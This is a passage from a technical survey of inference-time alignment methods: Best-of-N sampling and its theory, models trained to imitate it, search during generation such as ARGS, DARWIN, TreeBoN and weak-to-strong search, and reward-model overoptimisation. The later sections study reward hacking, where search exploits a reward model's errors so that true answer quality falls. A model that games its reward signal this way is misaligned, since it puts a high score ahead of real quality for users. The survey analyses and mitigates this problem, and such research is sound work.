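Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure success by the average true quality of the answers, on a numerical scale. They assume that the reward model's scores are close to the true quality of typical SFT answers, with an average squared error of ε², and that the SFT model gives good answers reasonably often, which they call coverage. They measure coverage against a better model by dividing its probability of giving each answer by the SFT model's, then averaging this ratio over the better model's answers. Lower values mean better coverage. A model that always gave answer C to the baking-soda prompt would have a coverage value of 1/0.1 = 10.

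They then show that no method which only samples and scores answers can guarantee a shortfall, relative to the comparison model, much smaller than ε times the square root of the coverage value. Best-of-N cannot guarantee even that. The upper bound on its shortfall has two parts, which behave roughly like

coverage/N + ε·√N.

The first part shrinks as N grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second part grows, because the reward model has more chances to pick an answer it has badly overrated. The choice of N that best balances the two leaves a shortfall that scales with ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is about 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the best possible method, ignoring constants and coverage.

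InferenceTimePessimism is an alternative to best-of-N sampling in which drawing more candidates does not make the selection more aggressive. It draws N answers and calculates a cut-off from their scores and a separate parameter that controls how aggressive the selection is. It then goes through a set of sampled answers in turn, rejecting any that score below the cut-off and accepting any other with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. It returns the first answer it accepts.

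Huang and colleagues compared Best-of-N with their method, InferenceTimePessimism, on school maths, competition maths, and multiple-choice questions in maths and chemistry. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, wrote the answers. InferenceTimePessimism did better on average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. On school maths with their weakest reward model, Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With ArmoRM, another reward model, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. The comparison favoured InferenceTimePessimism because they chose its cut-off parameter for the best result but fixed N at 8,192 for Best-of-N.

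They suggest that the results are close because these answers are either right or wrong. If the comparison model gives the correct answers in the same proportions to one another as the SFT model does, the probability ratio is the same for every correct answer. Their theory then predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal. They expect a larger gap on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as writing proofs.

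Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average quality is the wrong measure for such tasks. Labellers only compare answers, so a true numerical quality may not meaningfully exist. They also object to squared error, because multiplying every score by ten leaves Best-of-N's choices unchanged but greatly increases the error. They measure success by win rate instead, and define the reward model's error as the share of pairs of ordinary SFT answers that it ranks in the wrong order.

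They also measure the SFT model differently, by how much of the comparison model's probability exceeds M times the SFT model's, for a chosen number M. If the comparison model always gives answer C and the SFT model gives it with probability 0.1, the excess is 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 at M = 4 and zero at M = 10. This roughly means that ten draws from the SFT model are enough to find C.

Under these assumptions, Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. No method limited to sampling and scoring can guarantee a much better win rate or reach a comparable one with many fewer samples. The paper has no experiments.

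The theorems do not contradict each other. Huang and colleagues' negative result depends on rare answers whose quality the reward model gets badly wrong. A single terrible answer can greatly lower the average, but in a win rate it counts as one loss, the same as an answer slightly worse than its opponent. Sriraman and Block's measure is the closer match for benchmarks that count wins. Average quality is the better guide for applications where a few answers could do serious harm, such as medical advice. Sriraman and Block also show that a small ordering error does not guarantee good average quality.

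The guarantee weakens in proportion to N times the ordering error, which limits what their result implies for benchmarks. An error of 30% makes the guarantee empty even at N = 4. Labellers' disagreements account for part of the 30% error in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, but the true error would have to be far lower for the guarantee to be meaningful at N = 64. This limit applies to the worst-case analysis, and Best-of-N can still help a great deal in typical cases, as the last column of the table above suggests.

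The main theorem also uses the SFT model as the opponent. Sriraman and Block extend it to other opponents, such as GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, but only if every answer is at most L times as likely to come from the opponent as from the SFT model. The bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to L, which could be very large when the opponent is a much stronger model.

According to both papers, N can be too large. Sriraman and Block's remedy, which is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism, draws N candidates and returns one at random from the top 1/M of them. With M = 16, it chooses from the best four of 64 candidates or the best 40 of 640, so extra candidates make the selection more precise but no more extreme. Sriraman and Block prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have a much worse win rate than this rule, but they expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain the usual choice because both variants need tuning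 too.

### Training a model to imitate Best-of-N

Best-of-N multiplies the compute needed for generation by N, so several groups have trained a model to produce in one attempt the kind of answer that Best-of-N would choose. Search then happens only during training, which is a form of preference optimisation.

Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning the SFT model on the Best-of-N winners from many prompts brought only a marginal improvement. Amini and colleagues could not get a good balance of reward and KL divergence with this method either. It wastes data because the model learns nothing from the losing answers.

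BoNBoN, Gui and colleagues' method, also uses the worst of the N answers. The Best-of-N density determines how much more probable the best answer should become relative to the worst. On average, the difference between their log-probabilities should grow by

(N−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)).

BoNBoN derives the target gap between winning and losing responses from N. For N = 5, the target is 4 × 2.083 = 8.33. The loss penalises departures from this value in either direction, and a second term trains the model to imitate the winners. Meng and colleagues' "Instruct" pairs are the kind of data this method needs. DPO's loss on the same pairs keeps falling as the gap widens, so it sets no target, and β has to be chosen by trial.

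Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with N = 8 on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They report that the BoNBoN model had a much higher win rate than models trained with other methods for a similar change in answer length, their measure of side effects.

Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed BOND, which trains the model to match the Best-of-N distribution using a loss with two terms. One term penalises the model for rarely giving answers that Best-of-N would often return, and the other penalises it for giving answers that Best-of-N would seldom return. With only the first term, the model tends to spread its probability too widely, and with only the second it can collapse onto a few answers.

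BOND also avoids large values of N by repeatedly training the model to imitate Best-of-N with a small N. Best-of-2 applied to a model that already imitates Best-of-2 is equivalent to Best-of-4, and ten rounds of perfect imitation would be equivalent to Best-of-1,024. The practical version needs three samples per prompt at each step, one from the model in training and two from a slowly updated copy of it.

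On Gemma 7B, BOND achieved a better balance of reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models, which shows that imitating Best-of-N works at the scale of a real product. However, the main comparison was with reinforcement learning, so how BOND compares with DPO is still unclear.

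Amini and colleagues compared DPO with their version, variational Best-of-N, which uses reinforcement learning to match the Best-of-N distribution, with a reward based on the logarithm of an answer's rank. They started from a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, that wrote film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, so that more positive reviews earned higher rewards. They trained models with each method at several strengths and plotted win rate and average reward separately against KL divergence. They then counted how many points on the frontier came from each method. The frontier consists of the results that no other trained model beat on both axes.

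Variational Best-of-N made up half of the frontier in both plots. DPO made up 42% in one and 10% in the other, where standard reinforcement learning made up 33%. BoNBoN made up 4% and 7%, performing much worse than in its own paper.

This narrow test uses a small, old model and a task that has little to do with following instructions. The classifier that guided the training also measured the result, so the experiment shows how well each method raises a given score, not whether readers would prefer the reviews. Best-of-N, run at inference time on the original model, had the best trade-off, which none of the trained models fully matched.

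## Search while the answer is being written

Best-of-N generates every candidate in full before the reward model scores any of them. If a draft goes wrong in its first sentence, the compute used on the rest is wasted. Several methods therefore score the answer while the model is still writing it and use the scores to decide what comes next. They differ mainly in how much text the model writes between scorings, from a single token to a quarter of the answer.

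### Adding a reward to every token

ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li published in 2024, scores after every token. At each step it takes the tokens the model considers most likely, attaches each one to the text so far, and has the reward model score the result. Each candidate token v then gets a total,

total(v) = log p(v | prompt, text so far) + w · r(prompt, text so far + v),

and the highest total decides the next token. The formula resembles the shared target, with the weight w in the place of 1/β. But ARGS scores only the fragment and leaves out the possible continuations that the exact calculation would include.

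Suppose the prompt asks for two uses of baking soda in one sentence, and the model has written "Baking soda" so far. The numbers below are invented.

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability | Score of the fragment | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 3 | Total, w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.2 | −0.45 | 0.09 | 5.49 |
| "cleans" | 0.10 | −2.30 | 1.0 | −2.00 | 0.70 | 27.70 |
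| "absolutely" | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 1.4 | −8.79 | −5.01 | 32.79 |

At w = 0.3, ARGS picks "is", which the model would have chosen without a reward model. At w = 3, it picks "cleans", a good start for a one-sentence answer. At w = 30, a lead of 0.4 in the reward score counts for 12, so ARGS picks "absolutely", even though the model gives it almost no probability here.

Any weight between about 2.2 and 17 would pick "cleans", but a weight that works on this prompt may not work on another. If the reward scores are spread ten times as widely, w = 3 behaves like w = 30, and if they are bunched ten times as closely, it behaves like w = 0.3. Hung and colleagues attribute two faults to the fixed weight, generic text when the reward dominates and unaligned text when the language model does. In their test, ARGS lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's LC score from 26.0 to 22.5.

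### Replacing weak drafts every 40 tokens

DARWIN, the tree search that Hung and colleagues propose instead, has no weight to set. The reward model's scores only decide which drafts survive, so their scale does not matter. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Take an instruction from an archive, which at first holds only the user's own. Have the language model rewrite it in five ways that keep the intent but add detail, remove detail or change the phrasing.
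2. Start one draft for each rewritten instruction and write m = 40 tokens of each.
3. Have the reward model score all five drafts as answers to the user's original instruction.
4. Keep the best three. Overwrite each of the other two with a copy of one of those three, picked at random.
5. Write another 40 tokens of each draft, score and replace again, and continue until every draft has ended. Finished drafts stay as they are.
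6. Count how often each rewritten instruction was among the best three. Put the three most frequent into the archive, provided they led to a better answer than the instruction the cycle started from.

The next cycle draws its instruction from the updated archive. Scoring drafts against the original instruction is meant to filter out rewrites that drift from it. If a rewrite turns a request for a story about cats into one about dogs, the resulting draft should score badly and be dropped.

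Here is one replacement for the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", again with invented scores.

| Draft | Rewritten instruction | Score after 40 tokens | Text it continues from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain simply to a child why the sky is blue | 1.8 | its own |
| 2 | Use an everyday comparison to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue | 2.4 | its own |
| 3 | Describe how the atmosphere scatters light | −0.6 | copy of draft 2 |
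| 4 | Explain to a ten-year-old, step by step, why the sky is blue | 0.9 | its own |
| 5 | Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue and sunsets are red | 0.3 | copy of draft 4 |

Drafts 3 and 5 lose their text but keep their instructions. Draft 3 now continues draft 2's everyday comparison under an instruction to use physics. If the result is both simple and accurate, it may be among the best three at token 80, and instruction 3 then gets its first credit, even though the opening originally written under it scored worst. Draft 5 received a copy of the third-best draft rather than the best. This can help because a draft that is behind at token 40 may still finish ahead. Keeping three drafts instead of one raised the LC score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.5 to 30.5 after three cycles.

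The mixing slows the search. A language model normally stores its calculations for text it has already processed and reuses them for each new token. After a replacement, a draft combines one slot's text with another slot's instruction, so the model has to process everything again. Three cycles of DARWIN took 85.1 seconds on one graphics processor, while Best-of-15, which writes the same number of drafts, took 18.5. Part of the difference is that the cycles must run one after another, unlike independent drafts. Hung and colleagues match budgets by the number of drafts, so their comparisons give DARWIN more than four times the running time.

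The two halves of the method have opposite effects on answer length. Best-of-15 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 2,023 characters. Replacement without rewritten instructions reduced the average to 1,715, and three cycles of rewriting without replacement raised it to 2,472.

### Growing a tree from good openings

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the user's instruction unchanged and writes several continuations of the best openings. In the standard set-up, the model starts with 128 openings. With a limit of 192 tokens and four layers, each opening is 48 tokens long. The search keeps the best 32 and writes four different continuations of each, which makes 128 drafts again. It does the same at tokens 96 and 144. The reward model then picks the best of the 128 finished answers, as in Best-of-N. Every layer writes 128 × 48 tokens, so the whole search writes as much text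 as Best-of-128, but more of that text continues a promising opening.

To prune, Qiu and colleagues score a fragment by the logarithm of how much more probable it is under a DPO model than under the SFT model it was trained from, without using the reward model. For a finished answer, this score is the implicit reward in the DPO loss. For an unfinished one, it has a further meaning, which the earlier toy example can show. Suppose answers B and C open with the same words and answer A with different ones. At β = 1, the shared opening rises from a probability of 0.40 under the SFT model to 0.72 under the target, a log-ratio of 0.59. A's opening falls from 0.60 to 0.28, a log-ratio of −0.77, which is 1.36 lower.

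Now look at where the openings lead. A's opening always leads to a score of 0. The shared one leads to B, with a score of 1, three times in four, and to C, with a score of 2, once in four. Averaging exp(score) over the continuations and taking the logarithm gives

ln(0.75 · e¹ + 0.25 · e²) = 1.36,

against 0 for A's opening. The gap is the same. A perfectly tuned model would therefore measure how good the answers that follow an opening tend to be, whereas a reward model can only judge the fragment as if it were the whole answer.

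Real DPO models only approximate this. Qiu and colleagues warn that the ratio can compare only fragments of equal length and that a poorly trained DPO model would mislead the search. They also divide each token's contribution by roughly its position, which gives the first ten tokens of a 48-token fragment about two thirds of the weight. This weighting raised the win rate only from 61.5% to 62.1%.

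GPT-4 compared the results with those of Best-of-128, using 100 prompts per dataset and three runs. The table gives the win rates on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, for four limits on answer length. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

| Method compared with Best-of-128 | 192 tokens | 384 | 576 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, pruned by the ordinary reward model | 50.5% | 51.7% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
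| No tree, final choice by the DPO log-ratio | 64.9% | 51.3% | 43.1% | 39.3% |
| TreeBoN | 63.6% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 51.3% |

At 192 tokens, the tree does no better than choosing among 128 ordinary answers with the DPO log-ratio. It does better at 384 and 576 tokens. By 768 tokens the advantage is gone, although with a second DPO model the tree still won 58%. Qiu and colleagues also report that a tree of only eight drafts won 55% against Best-of-128 with a sixteenth of the compute, but a margin that small could be chance.

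A larger reservation is that TreeBoN needs an already preference-optimised model as large as the one it guides. The DPO model and the SFT model both have 8 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues compared TreeBoN with a beam search over a tuned model's own probabilities, and TreeBoN won 55% to 58% of the time. A comparison with ordinary answers from the tuned model would be more informative, because an operator who has that model can serve it at a tiny fraction of the cost.

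### Spending more of the budget on the opening

TreeBoN gives every layer the same number of drafts. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* that this spreads the effort too evenly. Their method, AdaSearch, divides the answer into blocks of equal length. For each block in turn, it samples candidates and keeps the one with the best score. A schedule sets the number of candidates for each block. For a four-block answer with a budget of twelve candidates, a uniform schedule is 3, 3, 3, 3; a decaying one is 6, 3, 2, 1; and a growing one is 1, 2, 3, 6.

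All of these generate as much text as Best-of-3. Drawing six candidates for the first block instead of three raises the chance that at least one is among the best tenth of the model's openings from 27% to 47%, but leaves no selection for the last block.

Quamar and colleagues support the decaying schedule with a measurement on 50 prompts. The variance of the reward model's scores across candidates fell by nearly half from the first block to the second, and by over three quarters by the fourth. They interpret this as a sign that the language model is uncertain about its opening and becomes more certain later. Part of the drop occurs because candidates for the fourth block share all the text before it and cannot score very differently, but under either explanation, choosing among candidates gains less in later blocks.

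The AdaSearch paper tested eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of prompts about harmlessness, on positive film reviews and on school maths. GPT-4.1 compared the answers with the model's ordinary ones. Averaged over the eight models, the win rate of AdaSearch's decaying schedule was 5 to 9 points higher than that of Best-of-30 at the same budget, depending on the dataset. On Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, Llama-3.1-8B won 78% of comparisons with AdaSearch and 69% with Best-of-30.

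AdaBeam applies the same schedule to a beam search, which carries several drafts forward from each block instead of one. On Anthropic's dialogues, the decaying schedule beat the uniform one by 2 to 5 points, depending on the model, and the growing schedule came last. With 300 prompts per model, any one of these gaps could be noise, but the order was the same on all four models tested.

These tasks may favour search effort spent early in the answer, because the first few words largely determine whether a model refuses a request such as how to hack a computer. Quamar and colleagues acknowledge that a plot twist in a story or the return statement of a program may matter more than the opening. They did not test general instruction following.

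One of their tables compares several small models with the 405-billion-parameter Llama on Anthropic's dialogues. Tülu 3's SFT model won 65% of the comparisons, and its DPO version won 71%. Adding AdaSearch raised the SFT model's win rate to 84% and the DPO model's to 85%, so on this task search helped the SFT model more than preference optimisation did. The win rates seem to depend heavily on the opponent, though. In the same table Best-of-30 lowered the SFT model's win rate to 57%, although the judge had preferred Best-of-30's answers to that model's ordinary ones 69% of the time.

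### Steering with the difference between two small models

The tuned and untuned models that TreeBoN compares can be smaller than the model that writes. Weak-to-strong search, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a small tuned model and its untuned version to steer a larger one. The large model writes several continuations of a draft, and the search keeps those to which the small tuned model assigns a higher probability than its untuned version does. A 20-token continuation with a log-probability of −24 under the tuned model and −31 under the untuned model scores 7, while one with log-probabilities of −28 and −27 scores −1.

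The subtraction is essential because a small model's log-probabilities mostly reflect what it has learned about language in general, which the large model already captures better. Subtracting the untuned model's log-probabilities leaves roughly what the tuning changed. When Qiu and colleagues pruned their tree by the DPO model's log-probability without subtracting the SFT model's, the win rate against Best-of-128 dropped from 62% to 22%.

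Weak-to-strong search carries a fixed number of drafts forward, so it can discard one that would have recovered. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, a paper for the AAAI conference of 2026, replace the beam with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. It keeps every fragment it has written and can go back to any of them. Each round has four steps:

1. Starting from the prompt, follow the most promising branch to a fragment that the search has not yet extended.
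2. Have the large model write several continuations of it.
3. Score each continuation with the small pair.
4. Pass the best score back up the branch, so that every earlier fragment carries the score of its best descendant.

Ding and colleagues pass the maximum value back up the search tree because the search needs only one good answer, whereas game programs pass back an average because an opponent will not cooperate. On a film-review task with Llama-3-8B, using the maximum scored 4.80 on the reward model used for evaluation, compared with 3.29 for the average.

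To choose a branch, the method adds a bonus for exploration to a fragment's score R:

R + c · P · √N_parent / (1 + N) · (1 + w · H).

P is the large model's probability for the fragment, N counts the visits to it, N_parent counts the visits to its parent (the fragment before it), and H is the entropy, which is high when the large model is unsure what comes next. The constants c and w set the size of the bonus. For example, if the parent has four visits, c = 1 and w = 0.5, a fragment with R = 2.0, P = 0.5, three visits and H = 0.2 gets 2.0 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 2.28. An unvisited fragment with R = 1.5, P = 0.3 and H = 1.5 gets 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.75 = 2.55, so the search tries it next despite its lower R.

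For instruction following, Ding and colleagues steered 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with a pair of 1-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and its untuned version. The prompts came from OASST1, a set of conversations from the OpenAssistant project. A separate reward model graded the answers, and Best-of-N used the same small pair as the other methods to choose its answer.

| Model that writes | Ordinary answer | Best-of-N | Weak-to-strong search | W2S-AlignTree |
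|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | −0.68 | −1.28 | −0.56 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.51 |

The small tuned model scored only 0.64 by itself, yet its guidance improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 1.45, so a weak guide can evidently help a stronger model. On the two instruct models in the table, the older and simpler weak-to-strong search did better than the tree, and it also did better when scored by a second reward model. The tree helped untuned models most, but untuned Llama-3-8B still reached only −0.10 with it, well below the 0.64 of the small tuned model guiding it. An operator would get better scores by serving the small model alone. All these scores come from reward models, and neither people nor a judge model compared the answers.

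### What the score of an unfinished answer is worth

ARGS, DARWIN and AdaSearch all use a reward model to score unfinished text. Reward models are normally trained on pairs of complete answers, so a fragment that stops mid-sentence is unlike their training data. These methods can work as intended only if the fragment's score still predicts the score of the finished answer.

Qiu and colleagues tracked the reward model's score after each sentence of answers that Best-of-N had chosen. In an explanation of statistical variance, the score fell by 6.1 at the sentence introducing a formula, then rose by 4.1 two sentences later, where the explanation of the symbols began. A search that stopped to compare drafts at the drop could have discarded the one that Best-of-N selected.

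The score of the first third of an answer barely correlated with the score of the whole answer, in a comparison of many answers. Cutting at the end of a complete thought helped only slightly. But the plot comparing these scores covers a single prompt and used an older reward model with 7 billion parameters.

Quamar and colleagues found the opposite on 50 prompts from Anthropic's dialogues. Partial scores strongly predicted the final score, and more so with every block. Some of that increase is automatic, because the fragment after the last block is the whole answer. The correlation would also be misleading if it was calculated across all the prompts together. Some prompts get high scores for almost any answer, which would make partial and final scores correlate without helping to choose between drafts for the same prompt. Qiu and colleagues plotted the comparison between drafts that a search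 needs, but only once. The tasks also differ, since on harmful requests the opening often does show how the answer will end.

DARWIN is a useful test because it uses FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the same reward model with which Qiu and colleagues' tree gained almost nothing. Hung and colleagues report that replacement helps, but the two papers' figures agree better than their conclusions. Hung and colleagues ran replacement without rewritten instructions on two models with 5, 10 and 15 drafts. In all six cases, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was lower than that of Best-of-N with the same number of drafts, and only the length-controlled score was higher. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 15 drafts, the raw win rate was 27.2% against 30.7%, and the length-controlled score was 32.6 against 29.9. Qiu and colleagues measured raw win rates. Together, the results suggest that pruning with this reward model produces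 shorter answers but not ones that the judge prefers more often. The full DARWIN method reached a raw win rate of 33.9%, but rewriting the instructions and then applying Best-of-N already gave 32.4%.

A weaker reward model does more harm when it scores partial answers than when it scores complete ones. When Hung and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 2-billion-parameter one, the LC score of Best-of-5 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 26.6 to 25.6. The score of one cycle of DARWIN fell from 27.0 to 21.2, well below that of the unmodified model.

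Two remedies were tried with DARWIN. Scoring every 80 tokens instead of every 40 raised its LC score by two points, but scoring every 100 tokens cancelled the gain. The result fell by about a point when each draft ran 25 tokens ahead before being scored. Differences of that size are close to the benchmark's noise, so they are weak evidence about whether either remedy works.

Another remedy is a scorer trained on unfinished text. For maths, process reward models do this by grading each step of a solution. With one of these models and a limit of 192 tokens, TreeBoN solved 51% of school maths problems and Best-of-128 solved 44%. At 384 tokens, enough to finish nearly every solution, both solved over 95%. Quamar and colleagues describe all their scorers as process reward models, but the one they used for harmlessness is a general model trained on human preferences. An essay or a piece of advice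 has no steps that are plainly right or wrong, so such a scorer is harder to train for open-ended requests. QAlign, the method of Faria and Smith, avoids this difficulty by scoring only complete answers.

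## When search trusts the reward model too much

Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, which may be high because the answer is good or because the reward model overrated it. Suppose eight candidates are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner is the answer with the largest upward error, so its score is on average 1.42 too high. With 64 candidates, it is on average 2.34 too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

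### Random errors and systematic ones

An overrated winner can still be a better answer than the others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much of a high score reflects quality when the score is true quality plus independent random error, both with a normal distribution. An answer that scores s points above average then has an expected quality above average of

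s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1, half of a response's apparent advantage is real on average. Such a reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, slightly better than the reward models Ouyang and colleagues tested on new labellers. The winner of four candidates would score 1.46 above average and be 0.73 better, while the winner of 64 would score 3.31 above average and be 1.66 better. Both the overestimate and the real gain more than double. Errors of this kind make search less effective, but more search never lowers the expected quality.

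Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contains only cases where the longer answer is better. It learns to reward length without limit, and search then finds answers so long that their quality falls. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The general problem, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is known as Goodhart's law.

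### The measured rise and fall

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before their quality falls. Paying people to label every answer would have cost too much, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

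The gold score rose at first and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-N: gain = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the small model's errors undo the improvement. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The Best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at 0.83 with a KL divergence of 2.8 nats, or about 43 candidates. At 1,000 candidates the gain is still 0.66, and it disappears only at about 180,000. The decline is slow because the KL divergence of Best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to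 N = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

Larger reward models gave higher peaks and a gentler decline. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters left the peak at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model any sooner.

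Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than Best-of-N to reach the same score, so the same divergence means different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Their curves were much more similar when Gao and colleagues plotted them against the small model's score instead. Reinforcement learning did worse at first but reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

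The gold model is a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between the gold scores and what people want. It also used GPT-3 models from before ChatGPT. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models to find how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each trained model, they measured the gold score of Best-of-N at values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the peak.

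Their theory treats each answer's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Below the peak, K limits the gain and more search helps, but beyond it the comparisons contain no more information for search to use. If the peak gain is exactly proportional to √log M, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 11%. The experiments also showed slow growth. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and only the two larger reward models gave statistical grounds for preferring the square root. The same pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels, and when Aouad and colleagues replaced Best-of-N with a sample-based approximation of the target that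 reinforcement learning aims for.

A fixed set of preference pairs limits how much search is worth doing. An operator with ten times as many pairs can usefully search more candidates but should expect only a modest improvement.

### One turning point, usually

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that the rise and fall follows from how these methods select answers. Their theorem covers methods, including Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, that have a single setting for search strength, such as N, where increasing it always makes higher-scoring answers more likely relative to lower-scoring ones. Under the theorem, if true quality is bounded, average true quality either moves in one direction as search gets stronger or has exactly one turning point.

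Here is an example. Let x be an answer's rank according to the reward model, from 0 to 1, and suppose its true quality is x − 0.5x¹⁰. The second term is negligible for most answers but grows quickly near the top, so quality rises with rank up to about x = 0.84 and then falls. The average of xᵏ for the best of N candidates is N/(N + k), so the average true quality is

N/(N+1) − 0.5 · N/(N+10).

| N | Average rank, according to the reward model | Average true quality |
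|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.657 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.670 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.633 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.552 |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.504 |

Results are best with six candidates and worse with 64 than with two, even though the reward model's scores improve steadily down the table.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a test for which pattern to expect. If quality rises with rank at the bottom of the ranking and falls at the top, as here, more search helps at first and then hurts. If quality falls at the bottom and rises at the top, search hurts at first and then helps. If it rises at both ends, more search always helps, and if it falls at both ends, any search hurts. Although the theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the decline happens in only some of these cases.

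The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded pattern of true quality. Suppose quality at rank x is 1 + x − 2x¹⁰ + x¹⁰⁰, which rises at first, dips near the top and recovers at the very top. Because quality rises at both ends, the theorem implies that more search always helps. But average quality goes from 1.33 at N = 1 to 1.35 at N = 2, down to 0.64 at N = 60 and back up to 0.93 at N = 1,000. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with search strength. The conclusion holds for Best-of-N if true quality, plotted against the reward model's ranking, changes direction at most once. That is plausible for a reward model that is right about ordinary answers and wrong about extreme ones, but an operator can't assume it without checking.

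### Accuracy on ordinary pairs

A common test of a reward model is how often it picks the better of two answers. The reward model in the table above scores well on this test, ranking about 93% of random pairs correctly, yet it makes Best-of-64 worse than Best-of-2. All its mistakes involve an answer from the top sixth of its ranking. Most random pairs contain no such answer, but Best-of-64 almost always chooses one.

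The accuracy of real reward models also varies widely with the task. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers to each question in three reasoning benchmarks. Their main reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the answers it chose were right 79.3% of the time at the best N and 71.5% at N = 512. With two newer reward models of similar size, accuracy also rose and then fell as N grew, and was lower overall. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% at the best N to 1.7% at N = 512.

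In one GSM8K question, about three people's laundry, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 candidates was long, worked through the problem in numbered steps and got the wrong result. It also omitted the final-answer line that the prompt required. In another question, about a pet shop, a short, correct answer in the required format ranked 976th.

### Three ways to hold back

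HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the turning point. It takes a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores, converts the reward-model scores to ranks and calculates how average true quality changes as search gets stronger. It then finds the setting where the change is zero. For the example in the table, that means solving

1/(N+1)² = 5/(N+10)²,

which gives N = 6.3, or 6 after rounding. The same method can set μ for Best-of-Poisson or λ for Soft Best-of-N.

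The first test used answers to a single prompt, with controlled errors in the reward model. When the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, Soft Best-of-N with a tuned λ achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary Best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. The second test used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on labels from a larger one, and tuning again avoided the decline in true reward. When a reward model's scores conflicted with the true ones throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no search.

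However, HedgeTune needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a judge model, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every query, since calibration happens only once. The calibration is then only as accurate as that substitute. If the true-quality curve changes direction more than once, HedgeTune may also find a minimum instead of a maximum, so the whole curve is worth plotting.

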